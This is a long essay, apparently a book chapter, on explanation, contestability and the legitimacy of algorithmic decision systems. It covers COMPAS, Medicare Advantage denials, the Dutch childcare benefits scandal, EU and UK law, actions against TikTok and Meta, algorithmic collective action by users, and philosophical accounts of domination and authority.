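In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously rejected Loomis's appeal. It held that judges could consider COMPAS scores within certain limits, and ordered officials to give sentencing courts written cautions about the software. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the court acknowledged concerns about how the scores related to race, and noted that Wisconsin had not calibrated the software for its own population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

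The court found no violation partly because the judge had also relied on factors independent of the score. If the score made no difference, the secrecy did Loomis little harm, but then it is hard to see why the judge needed the score. The cautions are also weak, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable for some groups still doesn't know how far to discount it. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' rights.

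The court could also have used disclosure in stages. Outside researchers had already found a suspicious pattern without seeing the formula. COMPAS made errors at similar overall rates for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend, and more often wrongly predicted that white defendants would not. A judge could have ordered Northpointe to show the formula to Loomis's lawyers and experts in confidence, so they could test the score without revealing the formula to competitors.

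### The argument for a right to explanation

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) defends a moral right that doesn't depend on what the law of any country says. She takes a right to be a limit on decision-makers' discretion that protects an important, widely shared interest, does so better than the alternatives, and has a tolerable cost. Her argument has five premises:

1. People have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. They need to be able to tell decision-makers what matters to them, plan their lives around the rules, and get mistakes corrected.
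2. This interest is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare systems and labour markets. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can look after themselves in this way.
3. Opaque rules threaten the interest, whether officials or software apply them.
4. People need explanations to protect it, because other kinds of information are not enough.
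5. Decision-makers can provide useful explanations at a tolerable cost.

If all five are true, people have a right to explanation. To satisfy it, an operator would have to state the rule and the main reasons for it, and say what people can generally do to get a better result. The reasons for a rule would usually reveal its goal.

Vredenburgh supports the fourth premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and was rejected each time. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a father with legal training, and they would learn very little from being told they had scored "red". They would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

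The fifth premise is more doubtful. An explanation that everyone can understand may be too simple to help, and a detailed one may be useless without an expert. Vredenburgh answers that a general account of the rule is often enough. Once Australians knew that Robodebt averaged people's income over the year, many could see why their debts were wrong. For harder cases, she wants free expert help, like the help caseworkers give welfare claimants. That would cost more than publishing a rule, but countries already pay for similar help through legal aid.

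Vredenburgh thinks institutions should not use a decision procedure that can impose a serious harm if nobody can explain its rules well enough for people to follow them. She allows more abstract explanations where a system distributes benefits, such as jobs, and a single refusal matters less.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reply in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that people have no right to an explanation in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation. MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)* summarises their view as that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. This is a serious objection to demanding a personal explanation of every decision, but a weaker one to asking operators to state their objective, because they already know it.

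### Human decision-makers are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that critics may hold software to a higher standard than people. Judges and managers often don't know why they decided as they did, and the reasons they give may be made up afterwards. On this view, software should have to give the kind of justification people give each other, but not a full account of its inner workings.

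This is right about inner workings, and Vredenburgh largely agrees. In her main literary example, Kafka's *The Trial*, a bureaucracy arrests and executes Josef K. without telling him the charge. She asks for rules and reasons, which human institutions can also give.

But the comparison doesn't excuse Uber. Drivers wanted to know how much of the fare the company kept, which Uber had shown them for years. They weren't asking for a complete account of how a model reached its result. A human manager who set a different commission on every trip and refused to reveal it would deserve the same complaint.

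### Knowing without being able to change anything

A driver who learns that Uber kept 40% of his last fare can't make the company keep less. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, complains that dynamic pay depends on processes that workers "cannot see, influence or meaningfully challenge". Disclosure lets workers see these processes but not influence or challenge them, and it may also help an operator claim that drivers knew the terms and accepted them.

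Vredenburgh concedes that people can't use an explanation of why the state refused them a benefit to overturn the refusal unless there is an appeals process. But people also won't use an appeals process if they can't tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

Information is more useful when people pool it. A single driver's records could show that he was earning less, but not whether this was bad luck. The records of 258 drivers showed how Uber's share varied, and Worker Info Exchange has used the results in its campaigns. A similar American project, FairFare, influenced Colorado's disclosure law. In both cases, drivers had an organisation that could collect the data and argue with the company or the legislature on their behalf.

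## Challenging a decision and challenging the goal behind it

Drivers who find out how much of a fare Uber keeps still lack *contestability*, the practical ability to have an outcome, or the rule behind it, reconsidered and changed. It requires five things:

1. *Notice.* People learn that an operator has made a decision about them.
2. *Reasons.* They learn enough about its grounds to say what is wrong with them.
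3. *A reviewer with authority.* Someone who didn't make the decision looks at it again, with the time and power to reverse it.
4. *A remedy in time.* The reversal arrives while it can still help.
5. *A way for errors to change the rule.* When a mistake keeps recurring, the operator fixes its cause as well as the cases of people who complained.

An appeals system can look complete even when it has no way to change the rule that caused the errors. During Robodebt, a tribunal member held in 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt, but the department kept averaging other people's income for more than two years.

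Appealing a decision is different from challenging the goal behind it. Suppose an insurer's software predicts that a woman with a broken hip will need 14 days in a nursing home, and the insurer stops paying on day 15. She can appeal by showing that she still can't climb her stairs, which means the prediction was wrong about her. But she might also object that the insurer built the software to find the earliest day it could stop paying, rather than the day patients are ready to go home. Evidence about her hip can't settle that objection, and the person who hears her appeal probably has no power to consider it.

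### A thousand denials

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, America's public health insurance for older and disabled people. Nearly all members need *prior authorization* for some treatments, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay. Some insurers use AI to review requests for authorization, but the published figures don't separate software decisions from staff decisions.

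KFF, a health policy research organisation, published the latest full figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

Out of every 1,000 denials, people appealed 115 and won 93 of those appeals. Nobody knows how many of the other 885 denials were wrong, so the table uses several assumptions about them. In the table, every reversed denial counts as an error, and every denial upheld on appeal counts as correct.

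| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials left standing | Share of all wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7%, the same as among appeals | 714 | 12% |
| 40% | 354 | 21% |
| 10.5% | 93 | 50% |
| 5% | 44 | 68% |

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the first row is likely too pessimistic. But appeals leave most errors uncorrected unless fewer than about one in ten unappealed denials were wrong. Patients and doctors would have to be remarkably good at spotting which denials to appeal for the rate to be that low.

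A reversal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. An insurer may also give in because arguing would cost more than the treatment. Either way the patient has waited, and a late approval may do much less good for someone who needs chemotherapy.

Insurers lost more than eight in ten appeals every year from 2019 to 2024. If they had used the appeals to correct their rules, one might expect that share to have fallen as they stopped issuing denials they kept having to reverse. But they could have fixed some rules while new errors replaced the old ones.

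KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer but less complete figures. In 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials of non-urgent requests. Federal rules don't require insurers to publish how many denials people appealed, so nobody can repeat the calculation above for 2025.

The same data suggest the choice of reviewer matters. In private plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, insurers reversed only 43% of denials on appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the marketplace plans. A government inspector has suggested that insurers look harder at their denials when they know an outsider will check them. The plans also differ in their members and the treatments they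 review, so this explains only part of the gap.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands appealed, but for years the courts upheld the rule that was ruining them. Since 2005, the Dutch tax authority had paid working parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their claims later. In 2013, journalists reported that gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits for people who lived in Bulgaria, and politicians demanded tougher action against fraud.

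That year the authority began to use a *risk classification model*, which learned from past cases to score how likely each application was to contain errors. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated not being a Dutch national as a risk factor. It also gave officials no reason for a high score, so they had to look for something wrong without knowing why an application had been flagged.

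Software selected only some of the families. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected a childcare agency in Eindhoven, and the authority stopped payments to around 300 families who used the agency, without first assessing each claim.

Most of the harm came from the size of the debts, and families lost homes and jobs over missing paperwork. Suppose a mother received €9,000 towards childcare that cost €10,000, but could prove only €800 of the €1,000 she had to pay herself. The authority would conclude that she had no right to any allowance and demand the whole €9,000 back. It also classed many parents as fraudulent or grossly negligent and refused them ordinary repayment plans.

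Parents could object and then go to court, but each part of the process failed them. Officials sent letters asking for more evidence without explaining what was missing. Some parents waited years for a decision on their objections. Parents who requested their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, had the power to help, but it held for years that the law required the authority to reclaim everything. Judges therefore checked whether officials had applied the rule correctly, and they usually had.

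Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had acted unlawfully towards the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman also criticised the families' treatment that year. The families' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept bringing cases, while journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament pressed for documents.

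The Council of State changed its interpretation in October 2019 and ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. The data protection regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, who can each receive at least €30,000.

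A better explanation of the risk score would have helped some of these parents, especially those the model flagged because of their nationality. It would not have helped the mother in the example, who really was €200 short and needed someone to change the rule.

### Rights against automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, contains the main European right in this area. It gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An operator can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must let the person put their case to a human being and contest the decision.

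A lender might try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by buying a credit score from an agency, having an employee reject everyone with a low one, and claiming that a human made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In the same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human checks before it deactivated some drivers' accounts were little more than symbolic.

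A phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

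In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that an operator could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The change would make automation easier to justify but keep the right to contest the result.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an operator relies on a high-risk AI system, for example in hiring or credit, to make a decision that significantly affects them. It covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help, which Article 22 of the GDPR often doesn't, but it doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. Its start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that determine which of these systems count as high-risk. The right will probably have little practical effect before then.

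Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main changes to these rules took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make solely automated decisions much more freely unless the decisions use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Organisations must still tell people about significant decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and offer human intervention. This shifts the law from restricting such decisions in advance towards letting people challenge them afterwards. The public therefore depends more on appeals, and few Medicare patients use theirs.

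The EU's Platform Work Directive gives gig workers stronger rights. A human must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. It must also consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes one, which gives the representatives a chance to question the system's purpose. Workers in a country that missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law may have to wait for these rights, because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law.

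Consultation gives workers a say but not a veto. The other rights described here mainly help one person dispute one result. A woman who is refused a loan can learn which data counted against her, but if the lender prefers to predict how profitable borrowers will be, she can't make it predict whether they will repay instead.

### Why no single user can appeal a ranking rule

A social media feed makes thousands of small decisions for each user every day, and none of them seems worth an appeal. A teenager can't reasonably ask a platform to reconsider placing a particular video eleventh. Any harm comes from the pattern of these decisions, which she can't see without knowing what other people saw.

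The platform may not have made an error either. A user who complained in 2018 that Facebook had ranked an infuriating post above a useful one would have been describing how its ranking formula worked.

Even if a platform agreed with a user who objected to its general ranking formula, it couldn't change that formula for her alone. Other users might like it as it is, and they would have as much right to a say as she does. The platform could give her a different feed, and EU law requires the largest platforms to offer one that doesn't use profiling. But the posts in that feed would still come from people who write for the default ranking. A challenge to the formula has to come from someone who can act for many users, such as a regulator, a state or a large group of users.

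### The EU's findings on TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings about feed design.

In February the European Commission found that TikTok's infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos, could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The Commission considered TikTok's existing measures, including screen-time limits, insufficient.

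In July the Commission accused Meta of building Facebook and Instagram to be addictive. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told the company to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and that the maximum fine would be around $12 billion. Users could presumably still turn these features on, so the change would give them a choice they now have to look for. Meta has a right to respond before any final decision. *What Meta's US Settlement on Child Safety Means for Europe* (Jahangir) quotes a comment that the Commission was still engaging with Meta after the company's American settlement in August.

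The November findings went further into how the feed chooses videos. The more people interact with a type of video, the more of it TikTok shows them, and the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* says this can create a "rabbit hole" of content about sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that the system takes repeated viewing of possibly triggering videos as "positive signs of interest". The Commission is objecting to TikTok's proxy, because a girl who keeps watching videos about extreme dieting may not want more of them.

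TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users had direct control over what they saw. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, reports this reply and supports the Commission's case, drawing on Amnesty International's research. In some of Amnesty's tests, the feeds of accounts posing as children went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, including some about suicide, in less than an hour. Test accounts can show how a feed responds to certain behaviour, but not how often real children behave that way.

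These findings are preliminary, so neither company has to change anything yet. Dittmer blames the slow process partly on the law, which requires regulators to show that a platform's own risk assessment was inadequate but doesn't first set clear design standards. She proposes making companies prove that their designs are safe. That would speed up challenges but also give regulators more power over feeds that many adults are happy with.

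### The American trials

American plaintiffs have mostly sued over harm to particular young people. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their services compulsively since childhood. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Both companies disagreed with the verdict, and Google's spokesman said YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge has refused to overturn the verdict, and WRKO's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that the companies were appealing.

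Thousands of similar cases are pending, and courts chose a few as tests to guide the rest. So far the companies have ended most of these test cases before a jury could decide. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the next two young plaintiffs settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported on 2 November that a trial that began with jury selection in late October ended when Meta and then Snap settled with two teenagers. A settlement gives a plaintiff a remedy sooner, but it doesn't establish whether the design was unlawful.

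The largest settlement does change the product. In August, Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, to pay at least $12 billion and change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) lists daily time limits that teenagers can't turn off, nighttime blocks that are on by default, and muted notifications during school hours. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies.

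The settlement restricts how long teenagers can use Meta's feed but hardly changes the ranking formula or the goal it is designed to achieve. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* points out that Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that they can choose a chronological feed. Few are likely to switch, since internal data from the litigation showed that fewer than 2% of users adopted some of Meta's optional safety tools. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, quote a Stanford researcher who notes that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll either.

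Teenagers had no formal part in setting these terms. Keller (2026) objects in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* that officials and companies negotiated the terms in private, with no meaningful chance for affected users to challenge them. A judge questioned the lawyers before approving Meta's deal, but she wasn't representing the users. The auditor's full reports will be confidential. Another $5 billion depends on Meta's competitors accepting similar rules, so the states have a financial interest in spreading terms that Meta helped write.

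The settlement also affects adults, because Meta must collect information about everyone to work out which users are under 18. Lawfare warns that this threatens people's ability to use the internet anonymously. Keller adds that states may be using settlements to obtain rules that the Constitution's protection of free speech would stop them from imposing by law. An adult who objects to the age check has the same problem as a teenager who objects to the ranking, because neither was a party to the settlement.

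### What users can do together

Users can also try to change a system's behaviour directly, by coordinating the data they give it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a group needs to be. In one of their strategies, members add a rare signal to their data and pair it with the label that they want the system to learn. If the system learns as well as possible from its data, the group's chance of success is at least:

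1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

- α is the group's share of the people in the training data.
- ξ is how often the signal occurs naturally.
- Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data point to a different label. It is at most 1.

Suppose a freelancing platform learns to infer people's skills from their CVs. A group that makes up 1% of its workers agrees to put an unusual character in their CVs and to list project management as a skill. If the character occurs in 0.1% of ordinary CVs and Δ is 1, the group's chance of success is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90%. After training, the platform will probably classify a member who includes the character as a project manager. If the group makes up only 0.1% of workers, the guaranteed chance of success falls almost to zero, though using a rarer character would restore it.

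Researchers trained language models on tens of thousands of real CVs from a freelancing platform and confirmed that small groups can have a large effect. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated music fans who placed a song at chosen points in their playlists. Fans who controlled less than 0.01% of the training data could get the song up to 40 times as many recommendations as songs that appeared equally often in the data.

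These results assume that the operator doesn't respond. A platform that notices the odd character can delete it. The method also works for anyone who can organise, including a record label that pays people to edit playlists. The method changes what the system learns but not its objective, so the music app still maximises the same thing as before.

Workers can put pressure on the operator itself by withholding work. Drivers for the American delivery firm DoorDash ran a campaign called #DeclineNow, in which they refused low-paying orders so that the software would offer them again at higher pay. *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign. In the model, average pay across all drivers always rose, but participants gained only if there weren't many more drivers than orders. With too many drivers, others took the better-paid orders while participants waited. The paper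 suggests that drivers organise in shifts to reduce the surplus.

The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok had a similar problem, since each would lose by leaving alone. A union or a users' association could help people coordinate, but it would have to keep members from defecting, and a few hundred couriers in one city would be easier to organise than a billion users of a feed.

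### The case against more appeals

Appeals cost money that an operator could spend on making better decisions. If people had appealed every Medicare Advantage denial in 2024, insurers would have had almost nine times as many appeals to hear, and doctors would have had to prepare them. Members would pay for some of this through higher premiums or reduced benefits. Some denials also prevent spending on unnecessary care. KFF reports that prior authorization for non-emergency ambulance trips saved traditional Medicare about $650 million over four years.

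People can also game an appeals process. Someone who knows he owes a debt may appeal to delay paying it. A clinic that wins most of its appeals might start appealing every denial, including the justified ones, and an overworked reviewer might grant many of those appeals. Charging a fee would discourage this, but it would also discourage people with good cases and little money.

People who appeal are unlikely to be typical, because they need to understand the decision letter, believe that complaining could work and have time to do it. AI assistants that draft appeals could help people who write badly, but would also make it easier to send hopeless appeals. An operator that corrects errors only when someone complains will help articulate people most, even if its software treated everyone alike.

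These are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone, but they don't justify leaving the other errors in place. An insurer could have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed. If 80 out of 200 were wrong, the insurer would know the problem was serious and could look for what those 80 had in common. This would cost far less than hearing every case, nobody could influence the selection by complaining loudly, and it would include patients who never thought of appealing.

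Sampling has the same limit as an appeal, however, because the doctors would judge each denial by the insurer's criteria. Similarly, a reviewer who checked a random sample of Dutch childcare debts in 2016 would have found that most followed the rule as the courts then interpreted it.

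## Who authorised the goal: consent, domination and legitimacy

Whether the public authorised a goal is a separate question from whether the goal is a good one. An elected parliament passed the law behind the Dutch childcare debts, and that law ruined families. Nobody outside Facebook approved the points system that made a significant comment worth thirty likes, yet many users were content with their feeds.

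*Legitimacy* is what makes it permissible for a body to exercise power over people. Critics who say that operators pursue goals "without public endorsement" may mean that nobody asked the people affected, that those people would say no if asked, or that the operator had no right to choose for them. Only the last is a complaint about legitimacy. A firm can lack that right even when everyone likes its choice, and a government can have it even when many people hate what it chose.

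The complaint rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators exercise power over people by setting their options and the information they see.
2. People must control the power that others have over them, or those who hold it must be able to justify it to them.
3. Neither clicking "agree" nor a general legal mandate achieves this.
4. So much of this power lacks legitimacy.

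The conclusion does follow from the premises. People who reject it have to say which premise is false, or which systems it doesn't fit.

### How much power operators have

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, defines power as the ability to significantly affect another person's interests, options, beliefs or desires when that person can't do the same in return. A lender that used to chase missed car payments by letter can now have software disable the car until the borrower pays. The threat is the same as before, but the borrower can be much surer that the lender will carry it out.

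Lazar measures power by its degree, its scope (how much of a person's life it covers) and its concentration (how many people one party has power over). Concentration can make tiny effects important. Suppose ten million voters are evenly split between two parties, and a platform changes the mind of one voter in 500, always in the same direction. The platform has almost no power over any single voter, but it has switched 20,000 votes and created a majority of 40,000.

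Shoshana Zuboff went much further in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), arguing that technology firms have acquired *instrumentarian power*, the power to know and shape people's behaviour for others' ends, using devices that record what people do. In her account, these firms differ from totalitarian rulers, who wanted to control their subjects' beliefs, because they don't care what anyone believes as long as behaviour becomes predictable and profitable.

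The writer Cory Doctorow replied in 2020 that Zuboff had taken the advertising industry's boasts about persuasion too seriously, and that the firms' real power came from monopoly. Evgeny Morozov objected that ordinary competition for profit explains much of what Zuboff attributed to a new form of capitalism. The small shifts of opinion in the experiment on X's feed give Doctorow's argument some support. But his objection doesn't refute the first premise, because a firm that controls the only place where someone's friends meet has power over her options, whether or not it can change her mind.

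The premise must be limited to operators whose power is large by at least one of Lazar's measures, because a corner shop also decides what its customers can buy, and nobody thinks it needs a mandate. The limit clearly includes a welfare agency that can stop someone's income and a platform with a billion users, but it probably excludes a recipe app.

### What is wrong with a kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of domination is the best-known support for the second premise. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes his 1996 definition, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other is in a position to make. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Nobody interferes with the slave, but he does everything with the master's permission and would be wise to keep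 the master in a good mood. In Prospect's *Just freedom Philip Pettit and the republican idea of liberty*, Pettit explains that people who live under someone's power lack freedom even if that person is very nice.

Interference can also occur without domination. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend restricts the drinker's choices but doesn't dominate him, because the drinker set the terms. If the friend decided to keep the key longer, even for the drinker's own good, that would be domination. A screen-time limit that a user sets for herself is like the original arrangement, while one that a platform imposes for her own good is like the friend's decision to keep the key longer.

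Hamilton applies the idea to a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window, in case targeted adverts on a shared screen give away the surprise. He changes his behaviour because of what the system might do. The Uber driver who felt pushed to accept unwanted jobs had more at stake, and he behaved like someone trying to keep a master happy, even if Uber never penalised refusals.

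Simpson thinks that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. He imagines a slave with three kind masters. No master can control him alone, but any two could together. The slave still depends on their goodwill, so by Pettit's reasoning they dominate him. Simpson argues that citizens are in the same position towards one another, because if they are strong enough together to restrain their government, they are also strong enough to act together against any one citizen. He concludes that either the state or the people will dominate each citizen, whatever institutions a society has.

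One reply is that only a single agent can dominate. On this view, an agent dominates if it could interfere if it decided to, with everyone else's intentions unchanged. An unorganised crowd of kind neighbours does not meet this condition, but a company whose management can change a ranking overnight does. Simpson argues that this reply fails as a defence of Pettit's theory, but it does mark a real difference between neighbours and platforms.

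The second premise doesn't need Pettit's full standard. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks only that people be protected from the *risk* of wrongful interference, which is a matter of degree. He adds that unaccountable power threatens two other values, that people should relate to each other as equals and that a community should shape the terms of its own life.

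### What, how and who

Lazar asks what power is used for, how it is used and who uses it. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the last question with a bail hearing. Joe might set the same bail conditions as Magistrate Smith and follow the same procedure, but only Smith is entitled to set them.

Facebook's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, finds many of the board's rulings reasonable and its procedures excellent. But the board exists because Facebook decided to create it, and in Lazar's view it has no authority to govern anyone.

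Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, governments wanted phone apps that would record who had been near whom. The apps worked properly on most phones only if they used a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had designed. The two companies chose a version that protected privacy but couldn't help health officials trace contacts by hand. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar leaves open whether they struck the right balance, but argues that elected governments' health authorities should have made that decision.

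Someone who cares mainly about results will find this hard to accept. If the companies chose well, it is not obvious what anyone lost, and citizens who distrust their government may be glad that a firm could refuse it a database of their contacts. People also happily take a medicine that works even if nobody can explain why. Lazar answers that medicine has three safeguards often missing elsewhere: trials can show whether the treatment works, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. No trial can show whether privacy matters more than contact tracing, because that is a choice between values, so it matters much more who makes it.

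John Danaher made a similar argument about government in 2016, which he called *the threat of algocracy*. An algocracy is a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people make public decisions. Danaher worried that citizens would be unable to take part in or understand these decisions, even if the decisions improved. He doubted that people could resist such systems or adapt to them well enough to remove the problem.

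Lazar imagines an extreme case, a place called Pre-Emptopolis, where people live mostly online and software makes it impossible to break the rules. Nobody there can steal or send a message that the designers have ruled out. Laws depend on people knowing about them and choosing to obey, so they have to be public and people can defy them. A driver can break a speed limit on purpose, go to court and argue that the limit is wrong. If her car can't exceed the limit, she can't protest in this way, and if the limit is built into software, she may not even know about it. A feed that stops recommending a kind of post without telling users already works this way.

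Automation can also reduce domination. Hamilton reports three reasons that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram gave for this in 2022: software has no will of its own to impose, it removes officials' discretion, and it doesn't get hungry or proud. A claimant who no longer needs to please a caseworker has gained something Pettit would count as freedom. But the discretion has moved to whoever writes the rules. Sparks and Jayaram therefore add that if a bank lends by algorithm, citizens need equal influence over the bank's officials, or the software will just transmit its creators' will.

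### What clicking "agree" can authorise

Consent normally changes what others may do. A surgeon may cut a patient open because the patient agreed. Operators likewise point out that their users accepted the terms of service.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar gives two reasons to doubt that better-informed consent would solve the problem. People can't consent on behalf of others, yet the data that one user shares lets a firm draw conclusions about people who never signed up. Consent also counts for little without a reasonable alternative, and he thinks giving up digital services altogether is too burdensome to be one. The first reason applies to residents whose streets fill with traffic because other people use Waze. The second applies more to a job applicant who must take an online personality test than to someone who can choose among several music apps.

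Defenders of the market can make a better case by pointing to continued use instead of the contract. Hardly anyone reads the terms, but people know what an app is like after using it for a month, and they can approve or reject it every day. A dissatisfied user can leave immediately without persuading anybody else, whereas a voter chooses between a few parties every few years and may be outvoted. Firms know the risk, and Facebook rewrote its ranking formula in 2018 partly because its staff feared that people would drift away. Users also pay nothing for services that are worth a lot to them. If the public had to authorise each product's objective, new services would arrive slowly, and majorities could vote down feeds that only a minority enjoys.

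This argument is strong where people can easily leave for a similar rival, because the operator then has little performative power for anyone to authorise. It is much weaker for the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok together, and it does not apply to someone with a bad credit score. Whether the third premise is true of a commercial system therefore depends on whether the people affected can realistically leave.

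In *Lecture I*, Lazar argues that somebody has to protect users from each other, for instance by stopping fraud and harassment, and that platforms are well placed to do it. People would therefore not be better off if platforms gave up their power. Lazar wants that power properly authorised, ideally through democratic procedures, rather than abolished.

### What an election can authorise

Public bodies usually rely on a law that gives them a general task, such as collecting tax. Pettit's theory explains why that can be enough. He argues in *On the People's Terms* that a state that coerces its citizens doesn't dominate them if they share equally in controlling those in power. His *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* explains that citizens need an equal share in imposing discipline on what the state does in their name, but that this doesn't require each citizen's consent or collective command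 over the state.

On this view, parliament can tell a tax agency to find underpaid tax and leave the scoring formula to its staff, since no country could hold a vote on every threshold. The agency's choice is legitimate if voters, courts and legislators can discover it, change it and, in practice, make the agency comply. Real democracies fall short of equal control because some groups have more money and better access to ministers. But that objection applies to everything a government does, not just its software.

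Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, are less willing to accept a general mandate. They argue that software governs people when it allocates benefits or assesses criminal risk, and that American governments routinely deploy it without legislation, public debate or consent. They would let bodies such as tribal governments and tenant councils block the use of a system in their own areas. This would give affected people real control, but families with the same needs could be treated differently on either side of a boundary.

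Mei and Broyde also warn against treating compliance as approval. After the EU passed the GDPR, Meta changed how it handles data worldwide. Some scholars read such changes as endorsement of European values, but Mei and Broyde think Meta was avoiding fines. Similarly, a courier who follows an app's instructions because he needs the money may not approve of them.

People subject to a mandate need to be able to trace it. Lazar imagines a town that secretly appoints 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish, the passer-by can't tell her from a busybody, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority. He wants every automated public decision to have an unbroken record linking it to someone the public authorised.

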